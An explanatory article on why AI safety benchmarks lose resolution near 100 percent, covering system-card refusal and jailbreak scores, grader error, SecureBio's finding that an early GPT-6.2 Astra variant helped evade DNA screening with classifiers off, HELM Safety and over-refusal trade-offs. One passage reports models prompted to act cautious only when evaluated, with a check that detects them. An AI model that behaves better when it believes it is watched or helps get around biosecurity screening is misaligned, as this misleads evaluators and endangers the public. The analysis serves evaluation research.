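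Another approach uses the middle of the curve, where scores are most informative. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, converts the difficulty into the time a person would need, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For frontier models released in 2025, that length was roughly 1 to 2.5 hours, and it was doubling about every six months. The trend is steady enough to extrapolate, but it describes tasks in general. When every current model fails a particular dangerous task, the results show that the task is too hard for them, but not by how much.

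## Company refusal tests near 100 percent

Tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests run into the opposite limit, because nearly every current model passes nearly every item. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports its test results and safety measures. OpenAI's earlier cards included a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. By August 2025, its recent models scored close to perfect on this set. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the set "relatively saturated", said it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and announced that it would soon stop publishing the results.

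On a saturated test in the same card, GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored slightly lower than its predecessor o3 on requests involving personal data and slightly higher on a closely related category. OpenAI attributed the first difference to noise and found that the second wasn't statistically significant either.

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks as a replacement, using longer conversations modelled on real ChatGPT traffic. On these benchmarks, the faster model, gpt-5-main, did better than its predecessor GPT-4o on two categories of illicit advice and worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, all by statistically significant margins.

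### What not_unsafe counts

OpenAI scored both sets with a metric called not_unsafe, which is the share of answers in which a language model grader finds no violation of the relevant policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its main metric the "safe completion rate", which differs slightly from a refusal rate. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training its models for what it calls safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows instead of choosing between full help and a flat refusal. If a user asks how a certain poison works, a general explanation without usable detail passes, and so does a refusal or an irrelevant answer. A program that refuses everything would score 100 percent, so the metric needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The system card plots the two against each other.

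The not_unsafe metric also does not measure how far an answer is from the line between safe and unsafe. The decline of gpt-5-main on sexual exploitation was statistically significant, but OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity. Conversely, a new model's score would rise if it broke the rules half as often but did far more damage each time.

### A threefold drop in failures, reported as "on par"

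The GPT-5 card also has a table of results on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its refusal tests and scored the answers with the same graders. The last two columns here convert the scores into failures.

| Type of request | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Failures per 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.985 | 0.995 | 15, then 5 | 3-fold |
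| Violence | 0.992 | 0.999 | 8, then 1 | 8-fold |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.995 | 0.999 | 5, then 1 | 5-fold |
| Sexual content | 0.991 | 0.995 | 9, then 5 | 1.8-fold |

OpenAI summed this up by saying that gpt-5-thinking "generally performs on par with OpenAI o3". In points that is fair, since no row differs by more than one. In failures it is a strange description. The step from 0.985 to 0.995 multiplies the odds of a safe answer by three, exactly as a step from 50 to 75 percent would, and nobody would call a model that went from 50 to 75 percent "on par" with its predecessor. (The eightfold figure is shaky because of rounding. A printed 0.999 can stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5 failures per 1,000.)

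The card also describes gpt-5-main as "close to parity" with GPT-4o, and for these faster models the description is accurate. Failures per 1,000 were 66 for gpt-5-main against 63 for GPT-4o, 52 against 45, 22 against 19, and 33 against 39.

Whether the threefold drop was real depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI did not print beside the table. With 200 prompts, the scores would mean one failure versus three, and two equally safe models would differ by that much about 60 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, they would mean 5 failures versus 15, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4 percent of the time.

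An evaluator who plans such a comparison in advance can use the standard formula for the number of prompts per model,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 1.5 and 0.5 percent, n is about 1,550. For scores of 50 and 75 percent, which represent the same improvement in log-odds, n is about 55, so the ceiling raises the required sample size nearly thirtyfold.

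Giving both models the same prompts helps to tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one model fails and the other passes, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. If the older model fails 15 of 1,000 shared prompts and the newer one fails only 5, all among those 15, the models differ on ten prompts, and all ten favour the newer model. Chance would produce a split that uneven 0.2 percent of the time. If the failures don't overlap at all, the split is 15 to 5 and the probability is 4 percent. Readers could do this calculation if a company published its item-by-item results, but they can't do it from two scores rounded to three decimals.

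### Mistakes by the grader

All of this assumes that the grader is right. Let f be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and a the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The failure rate that the evaluator observes is

observed rate = f·s + (1 − f)·a.

Suppose the grader performs well, catching every unsafe answer and wrongly flagging only 1 percent of safe ones. The table shows what happens when a developer halves the true failure rate.

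| True failure rate | Observed before | Observed after halving | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 10.9% | 48% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 3.48% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 1.50% | 1.25% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 1.05% | 1.02% | 2% |

The grader wrongly flags about 1 percent of harmless answers, so a model that never fails would score 99 percent. These mistakes hardly matter when the true failure rate is 20 percent. At 0.5 percent, they make up two thirds of the flagged answers, and a developer who halves the real failures sees the measured rate fall by only a sixth. It takes about 35,000 prompts per model to show that this improvement is not due to chance, compared with about 9,400 with a perfect grader.

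An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for f, which gives (observed rate − a)/(s − a). Near the ceiling, a small error in a can change the result a lot. With an observed rate of 1.5 percent, the formula gives a true rate of 0.7 percent if a is 0.8 percent and 0.3 percent if a is 1.2 percent. To estimate a to within 0.2 points, people would have to check about 9,500 safe answers by hand.

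The grader can't have raised many false alarms on the GPT-5 jailbreak tests. A score of 0.999 means that it flagged about one answer in a thousand, so it can't have wrongly flagged 1 percent of them. Flat refusals are easy to grade, but false alarms are probably more common on safe completions, which OpenAI now trains its models to write. These answers discuss a dangerous subject but leave out the dangerous part.

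A high score sets no such limit on the number of unsafe answers the grader misses. If the grader misses half of them, a true failure rate of 0.2 percent also produces a score of 0.999. When few answers are flagged, people can quickly re-read them all and remove the false alarms. To find the unsafe answers the grader missed, they also have to read a sample of the answers that passed.

### A harder set with few prompts

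OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks from cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so that scores could still improve. It runs them without ChatGPT's filters and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for several generations of reasoning models. The table shows five of them as percentages; Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family.

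| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
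| Sexual | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform much like earlier ones except on gore. Scores do not rise steadily from model to model. GPT-5.1 was already at or near the ceiling in two of the rows, even though OpenAI had made the test set to avoid ceiling effects.

Every extremism score matches a multiple of 1/53 and every gore score a multiple of 1/65, so these categories probably contain 53 and 65 prompts, or multiples of those numbers. If there are 53 extremism prompts, GPT-5.5's fall from 100 to 92.5 percent in that category is a difference of four answers.

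Fewer prompts are needed away from the ceiling. A score of 80 percent on 65 prompts gives about as precise an estimate of a model's log-odds as 99 percent on 1,000. But 65 prompts are still few, so when OpenAI calls two models comparable, it may mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference. GPT-5.5 Instant, a model that answers without long reasoning, scored below its predecessor GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories. OpenAI marked the declines in gore (86.7 to 70.3 percent) and sexual content (85.7 to 80.6 percent) as statistically significant. It called the models comparable in every other category, including hate, where the score fell from 90.4 to 82.7 percent, a bigger drop in points than the one for sexual content.

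If the previous model passed all 53 prompts, its successor has to fail at least six before the McNemar test shows a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. Five failures, a score of 90.6 percent, would not be a significant change. The standard set could not separate models because they all scored near the top, while a small hard set can fail to separate them because it has too few prompts. In both cases a company can truthfully report that it found no significant difference, but this does not show that the models are equally safe.

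New tests also saturate quickly. OpenAI added simulated conversations about mental health, in which a second model plays a difficult user, partly because older tests had saturated. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 81.8 percent on them, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100, and the next two models scored 100 and 99.9. On a test of malicious instructions hidden in connected apps such as email, the score rose from 56.1 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant, and by September 2026 OpenAI had retired that test as saturated.

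The 99.9 percent score on mental health is a share of messages rather than conversations. If each conversation has 20 model replies, one unsafe reply in a thousand could mean one unsafe reply in every fifty conversations.

### When old failures become the new test

A test built from prompts that existing models failed is biased, because some of those failures were bad luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. An evaluator who keeps only the failed prompts therefore selects for bad luck, much of which disappears when the same models are run again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

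A hypothetical model A is tested on 10,000 prompts. It has a 2 percent chance of failing on each of 9,000 prompts and a 50 percent chance on each of the other 1,000, which hit a weak spot. One run produces about 180 failures in the first group and 500 in the second, and the evaluator builds a new test from these 680 prompts. Model B has the same 6.8 percent failure rate as A over the full 10,000, but its weak spots are unrelated to A's.

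| Model and run | Score on the 680 prompts |
|---|---|
| A, on the run that selected them | 0% |
| A, run again without any change | 63% |
| B, equally safe overall | 93% |

If the evaluator uses A's original answers as the baseline, A appears to improve by 63 points although it has not changed. Running A again before making comparisons removes this false gain, but not the remaining 30-point gap between A and B, which exists because the evaluator searched for A's weaknesses and not B's. If the test had been built from B's failures, A would have been the one to score 93 percent.

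OpenAI takes its comparison scores from recent versions of the older models, which should avoid the first mistake. Whether it avoids the second depends on which models' failures went into the set. The five columns in the table above can be compared fairly if all the failures came from models older than GPT-5.1. If OpenAI has since added failures from GPT-5.4, that model is at a disadvantage.

OpenAI acknowledges the effect for one of its jailbreak tests. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 refused less often than Astra did, which OpenAI says in the card is expected because the prompts targeted those two models and their predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which is a sensible check on whether Astra had merely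 learned one attacker's habits. It does not fix the selection problem, because the held-out attacker was also trying to beat older models. To measure how much safer Astra is, the set should include attacks aimed at Astra with equal effort.

Comparing scores across cards is even riskier. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. It has merged the old hate and harassment categories into one. Test settings can also differ. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most usage is at that setting.

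A test set meant to be harder can also turn out to be easier for a newer model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports how often the model gives a harmless answer to a harmful request made in a single message. The overall rate was near 98 percent, though the model failed far more often in one category than in the rest, and it scored higher on a set that was supposed to be harder. "Harder" may only describe what troubled an earlier model. An average can also easily hide a weak category. If nine of ten equal-sized categories score 99.5 percent and the tenth scores 85, the average is about 98 percent, but the tenth category accounts for more than three quarters of the failures.

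### How often ordinary conversations go wrong

OpenAI also began to publish estimates of how often people receive a harmful answer in everyday use, which none of these tests is meant to measure. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took anonymized conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a replacement for the last reply, and used an automatic grader to label the result. It estimated that 99.9534 percent of the new model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, without counting any filters around the model.

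That is 466 violations per million outputs. On the production benchmark for hate, which now includes harassment, the same model's 94.3 percent corresponds to 57,000 per million, over a hundred times as many. Both figures can be right because the benchmark uses conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, while the lower rate covers traffic that is mostly ordinary requests, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets. At the lower rate, a billion user messages would still produce 466,000 replies that break the policy.

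Reporting such an estimate to four decimals overstates its precision. To estimate a rate of 466 violations per million conversations to within 10 percent, an evaluator needs to observe about 380 violations, which requires about 820,000 conversations. Grader errors matter even more here than in the jailbreak tests. If the grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 2,000, a model that never harasses anyone will appear to commit 500 violations per million, slightly more than OpenAI estimated. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. The company used the GPT-5.4 estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations, which they can probably detect.

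The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 conversation turns, or 86 per million. This is four fifths lower than the figure from four months earlier, but the two can't be compared because OpenAI had meanwhile changed its method so much that it considered a fair check of its own GPT-5.5 estimates infeasible.

OpenAI was able to simulate GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and compare the results, which were about equal overall. Replies with forbidden sexual content rose by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of the total, and bad replies on mental health fell by roughly 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. The rates for sexual content would be not_unsafe scores of 99.95 and 99.93. An evaluator needs about 185,000 conversations per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size at OpenAI's 10 percent significance level.

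The 40 percent figure is uncertain. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, so at that level up to one in ten unchanged categories will look changed. When OpenAI compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's real traffic, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarer categories. Some of that error should cancel when both models go through the same simulation. Even so, this way of reporting a small failure rate is far more informative than a score near 100, because it includes the rate per 100,000, the relative change and the size of the likely error.

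### Refusals by the model and by its filters

OpenAI released its newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. In his newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A change like that can restore a safety score by making the model refuse more, without necessarily making it harder to trick.

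An outside test of the same release found a much larger change, which did not appear in the results for the finished product. SecureBio, which tests how useful AI models are for biological attacks, received early access on October 26. In one of its benchmarks, SecureBio asks a model to help get around the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the model with different safeguards. Some lack the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous biology and block it regardless of what the model does.

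| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Three configurations with production safeguards | 100% |
| Early variant, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Variant with no biological safeguards at all | 0% |

Earlier pre-release models had refused all of these requests even with the classifiers off. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of them without the classifiers, but tests of only the complete system would have shown 100 percent for both.

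A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past the classifier and the model then complies. If the classifier stops every request in the test, the system scores 100 percent no matter how often the model refuses. Suppose attackers can get one request in a thousand past the classifier. Out of a million attempts, 1,000 reach the model. A model that refuses everything answers none of them, while one that refuses 2.1 percent answers 979. SecureBio says requests could reach the model if a jailbreak bypasses the classifiers or if OpenAI switches them off for customers with trusted access.

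The 2.1 percent figure slightly understates how safely the early variant behaved. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk, but points out that the user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. A count of refusals misses these answers, which are neither refusals nor quite what the user asked for.

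SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. One variant then refused every request on the same benchmark where SecureBio had found the failure. Its 100 percent score is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this particular behavior, but weaker evidence about how the variant handles similar requests.

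## HELM Safety: a public leaderboard where most models pass most items

System cards usually report totals without showing which prompts each model failed. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives models from different companies the same prompts and publishes each model's result on every prompt. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HELM Safety* with 24 models and five existing datasets.

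| Dataset | What the model has to do | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Choose the unbiased answer to a multiple-choice question about a social group | 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuse short, blunt requests for help with severe harms | 100 |
| HarmBench | Refuse requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and misinformation | 321 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Refuse requests from people's past attempts to provoke harmful answers | 38,961 |
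| XSTest | Answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refuse harmful ones | 450 |

HELM Safety uses only a sample of the prompts in the largest sets. A later release used 400 prompts from HarmBench and 995 from AnthropicRedTeam, according to *HarmBench* and *Anthropic Red Team*, two entries in the Stanford AIMS Lab's public bank of test results.

BBQ's score is the share of correct choices. On the other four datasets, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) grade every answer, and HELM Safety averages their grades. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the unweighted average of the five dataset scores, so one of the 100 blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests affects it four times as much as one of the 400 harder requests in HarmBench.

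Kaiyom and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests as a low bar. When HELM Safety launched, they already warned of "potential saturation" because the best models scored so high.

### One wide gap and four narrow ones

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, lists the results of six models from an October 2025 release in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The third column here averages the results on the four datasets other than HarmBench.

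| Model | HarmBench | Other four datasets | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.983 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.983 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.980 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.968 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.965 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.948 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are 58 points apart on HarmBench. Because the overall score averages five datasets, this difference adds only 11.6 points to the gap between their overall scores. The other four datasets together add 2.8 points, so HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the overall gap.

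If only one of k datasets separates the models, averaging divides its gap by k. With nine saturated datasets beside HarmBench instead of four, HarmBench's 58-point gap would shrink to less than 6 points in the average. Maintainers could add those datasets for a good reason, such as covering more kinds of harm, but doing so would make the models look more alike.

The two leaders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have nearly equal overall scores of 0.98 and 0.97. They differ more on HarmBench, where GPT-5 lost 2 points out of 100 and Claude lost 8. If those scores are treated as the share of 400 prompts passed, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise.

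### An audit of 81 models

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined item-level results for all 81 models with complete data in HELM Safety's release 1.17.0. To test whether the leaderboard measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, they excluded BBQ and used only the harmful prompts in XSTest. They counted an item as passed only if both graders gave the model's answer the highest mark.

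Even under this rule, mean pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94. The 81 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, which were already old, to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. These three datasets therefore fail to separate most of the models, including weak ones. The mean pass rate on HarmBench was 0.67, which left enough variation to analyse.

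The Stanford AIMS Lab nevertheless lists HarmBench as saturated too. This is consistent with a mean of 0.67 across the whole pool, because saturation concerns the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 on HarmBench in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 0.98 a year later. The set of prompts may have changed in between, but the best models have scored near the maximum since the leaderboard began. HarmBench can still show that Grok 4 is far behind GPT-5, but it can't measure much improvement beyond GPT-5.

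HELM Safety also runs an easy form of HarmBench, which makes each request directly instead of using the original benchmark's 16 attack methods. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on both the direct requests and a version that adds machine-generated text known to weaken refusals. Scores were about 26 percent lower on average with the added text.

| Model | Direct requests | With attack text | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
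|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 29 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 8 | 0.5 |

The attack seems to have hurt Haiku almost three times as much as Sonnet when measured in points. It hurt them about equally in log-odds, and the drops differ in points because Sonnet started closer to the ceiling. GPT-4o mini scored below Haiku on direct requests but above it under attack, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

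### How saturated is saturated?

Stewart and colleagues called three datasets saturated because nearly everyone passed. Akhtar and colleagues wanted a number that anyone could compute from a leaderboard. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, in three steps:

SE = sqrt((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²).

The first line is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. R is the difference divided by that standard error, and S converts R to a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the top five models' scores are close together relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. They count 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated. All 29 have an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them have an index of at least 0.9.

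The result depends heavily on n_eff, the effective number of items, which the paper sets to the square root of the actual number of items. Suppose the best model scores 0.98 and the fifth best 0.95 on a test with 400 items, which gives an n_eff of 20.

| Rule for n_eff | n_eff | R | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the number of items | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 | very high |
| Square root (the default) | 20 | 0.52 | 0.76 | high |
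| Full number of items | 400 | 2.32 | 0.005 | very low |

The same five models on the same test are tied under the default but clearly different with the full sample size. Switching to the full sample size raises the index to the power √n, which brings most values close to zero. Here √n is 20, so an index of 0.76 falls to about 0.004.

Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity themselves. When they used the full number of items, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) kept their label. They point out that most of the others moved to a neighbouring label and that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks to replace first. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is much less reliable, because another equally common convention would give a different count.

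The square root makes sense if many prompts are near-copies of each other, since 400 variations on 20 requests provide little more evidence than the 20 do. But a fixed square root assumes the amount of repetition, which differs between benchmarks and would have to be measured for each one.

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks with larger test sets, and they recommend larger sets partly for that reason. Some of this difference follows from the formula for the index. Scores of 0.98 and 0.95 give an index of 0.76 on 400 items but 0.26 on 10,000, even though the gap between the models is the same. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks that kept their test questions private showed no visible difference in saturation,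 but only four of the 60 did so.

Most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or coding. Only a few, such as AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA, relate to safety, so the study gives no reliable estimate of how many safety benchmarks are saturated.

### When everyone should pass

Saturation is sometimes good, since on a valid test it can mean models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues consider it a problem only when it reflects a loss of resolution.

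SimpleSafetyTests is a good candidate for mastery because its requests are so plainly dangerous that a developer should want a perfect score. In 2024, two leading models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, refused every request except one for an email persuading strangers to send money. Both acknowledged that the request might be unethical but wrote the email anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 later scored 1.00, which is real progress on a task that matters. The test remains useful as an alarm, since a new model that scored 0.90 would have something badly wrong with it.

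High scores show mastery only of the tested task. A model that fails 3 percent of direct requests still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate that would be serious at the scale of a popular chatbot. A model that refuses direct requests may also still comply with disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2 points on HarmBench's direct requests and 12 when Kaiyom and colleagues added the attack text.

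### Buying refusals with over-refusals

When a model can't perfectly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, making it refuse more readily blocks more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

A standard model from the study of human perception shows how sharply refusals of harmless requests rise as a chatbot's safety score nears the ceiling. Suppose a chatbot rates the danger of each request and refuses everything above a cutoff. Its ratings of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes follow two bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are three standard deviations apart for one chatbot and four for another that separates the two kinds of request better.

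| Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused, curves 3 apart | Harmless lookalikes refused, curves 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 25% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 18% |

The first chatbot's developer can raise its refusal rate from 95 to 99.9 percent by moving the cutoff, without making it any better at recognizing danger. On a refusal test this looks like a fiftyfold reduction in failures, but the chatbot now refuses more than half of the harmless lookalikes. The second chatbot can reach 99.9 percent while refusing a third as many of the lookalikes, yet a refusal test gives both the same score.

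The pattern appears in real models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on refusal tests correlate negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. These correlations describe differences between models and do not prove that every developer faces the same trade-off. A developer can improve a model's scores on both kinds of test by making it more discerning, as the change from the second column to the third shows.

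XSTest gives HELM Safety only a little protection against over-refusal. A model that refused every request that sounds dangerous, but answered BBQ's questions as well as the six models above, would score 1.00 on three datasets and about 0.97 on BBQ. If half of XSTest's prompts are harmless, it would score 0.50 there. Its overall score would be 0.89, higher than those of DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, even though it would frustrate users. XSTest is also too easy to reveal milder over-refusal, since all six real models scored at least 0.95 on it.

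Averaging a refusal test with an over-refusal test creates a different problem, because opposite behaviors can get the same score. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, 26 older models were given 150 harmless but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic ones. The overall score counts answers to the harmless prompts and refusals of the toxic ones. Claude 2.1 and the largest Llama 2 model both scored 0.50, as would a program that refused every prompt or one that answered every prompt.

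Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much this cancellation matters. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of models from 25 well-chosen items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raised the score on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average measures how strict a model is, which is not the same as how safe it is. The original average doesn't clearly measure anything, because strictness raises two of its scores and lowers the third.

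### Three factors and ten questions

Item response theory could summarize results better than an average because it weights items by how informative they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified three common factors behind their eight benchmarks and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The groups do not match the benchmarks' labels. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in literary styles belong to the refusal strictness factor, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test but is grouped with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. AdvBench, another refusal test, and a benchmark of health questions form the contextual harm factor.

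The third factor may partly reflect the method of grading, because AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by matching strings of text. The others use language models, classifiers or similarity measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names only summarize patterns in the data, and that they can't settle whether there are two factors or three. Adding the third factor raised the explained variance from 69 to 77 percent.

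With adaptive testing, about ten items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This is 97 to 99 percent fewer items, so a developer could run the test on every intermediate version of a model during training. However, the short test has the same ceiling as the full benchmark, so it won't separate two models that both score 0.98 on the full benchmark.

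Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the fitted statistical model to look for faked good behavior. They told AI models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for all HarmBench items, and others only for one category of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. Models that were selectively cautious often had odd results, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. A statistical check caught at least 90 percent of these models while wrongly flagging 10 percent of ordinary ones. It caught only 35 percent of the models that were cautious throughout, because their results resembled those of ordinary strict models. An auditor could catch most of those by comparing their scores with earlier ones, since the instruction typically raised ability by 1.7 units of log-odds, but only if the earlier scores left room to rise.

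### A perfect score has no best estimate

Item response theory estimates a model's ability as the value of θ that makes its results most likely. If a model passes every item, no finite estimate exists, because a higher θ always makes those results more likely. Briggs demonstrates this with a two-item test in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*. A pupil who gets one item right and one wrong has a single most likely ability, but for a pupil who gets both right, the likelihood keeps rising as θ goes to infinity. In his data from 1,500 pupils in Colorado, the two with perfect scores received estimates of plus infinity, and the one with a score of zero received minus infinity.

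Statisticians usually solve this with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the results about how ability is distributed. The standard choice is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps the estimate finite by making extreme abilities improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this prior.

For a perfect scorer, the prior then determines a large part of the answer. Take a test of 100 identical items with discrimination 1 that an average model passes half the time. A model that passes all 100 gets these estimates:

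| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated ability | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| No prior | infinite | 0% |

The model's responses are the same in every row, yet widening the prior cuts its estimated failure rate to a third, and no test result can establish which prior is correct. A worse problem for a leaderboard is that two models that pass every item always receive the same estimate. Item response theory, like a percentage score, can rank them above a model that failed an item, but it can't rank them against each other.

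When the Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a simple version of the model to HarmBench, one of the 81 AI models had the same result on every item, so its ability had no finite estimate. In the lab's data from BOLD, which tests whether models produce toxic text, the same was true of 10 of 42 models, and the fit did not converge.

The same problem affects items as well as models. If every model passes an item, the data show only that it is easier than anything the models would fail, not how easy it is. If an item splits the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination becomes infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with both problems by dropping items with no variation and adding priors for the rest. To check the effect of the priors, they fitted two halves of their pool separately. The 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept 38 percent of their discrimination in the other without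 the priors and 76 percent with them.

### Does one ability explain HarmBench?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assumed that each model has a single ability per benchmark. Stewart and colleagues tested that assumption on HarmBench, which contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and scored each on how well it predicted the hidden results. The score was the log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting the overall pass rate of 67 percent would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

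| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One ability, equal discrimination for all items | 0.330 |
| One ability, separate discriminations | 0.470 |
| One ability, separate discriminations and a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, one per kind of item, separate discriminations | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per subject, separate discriminations | 0.255 |

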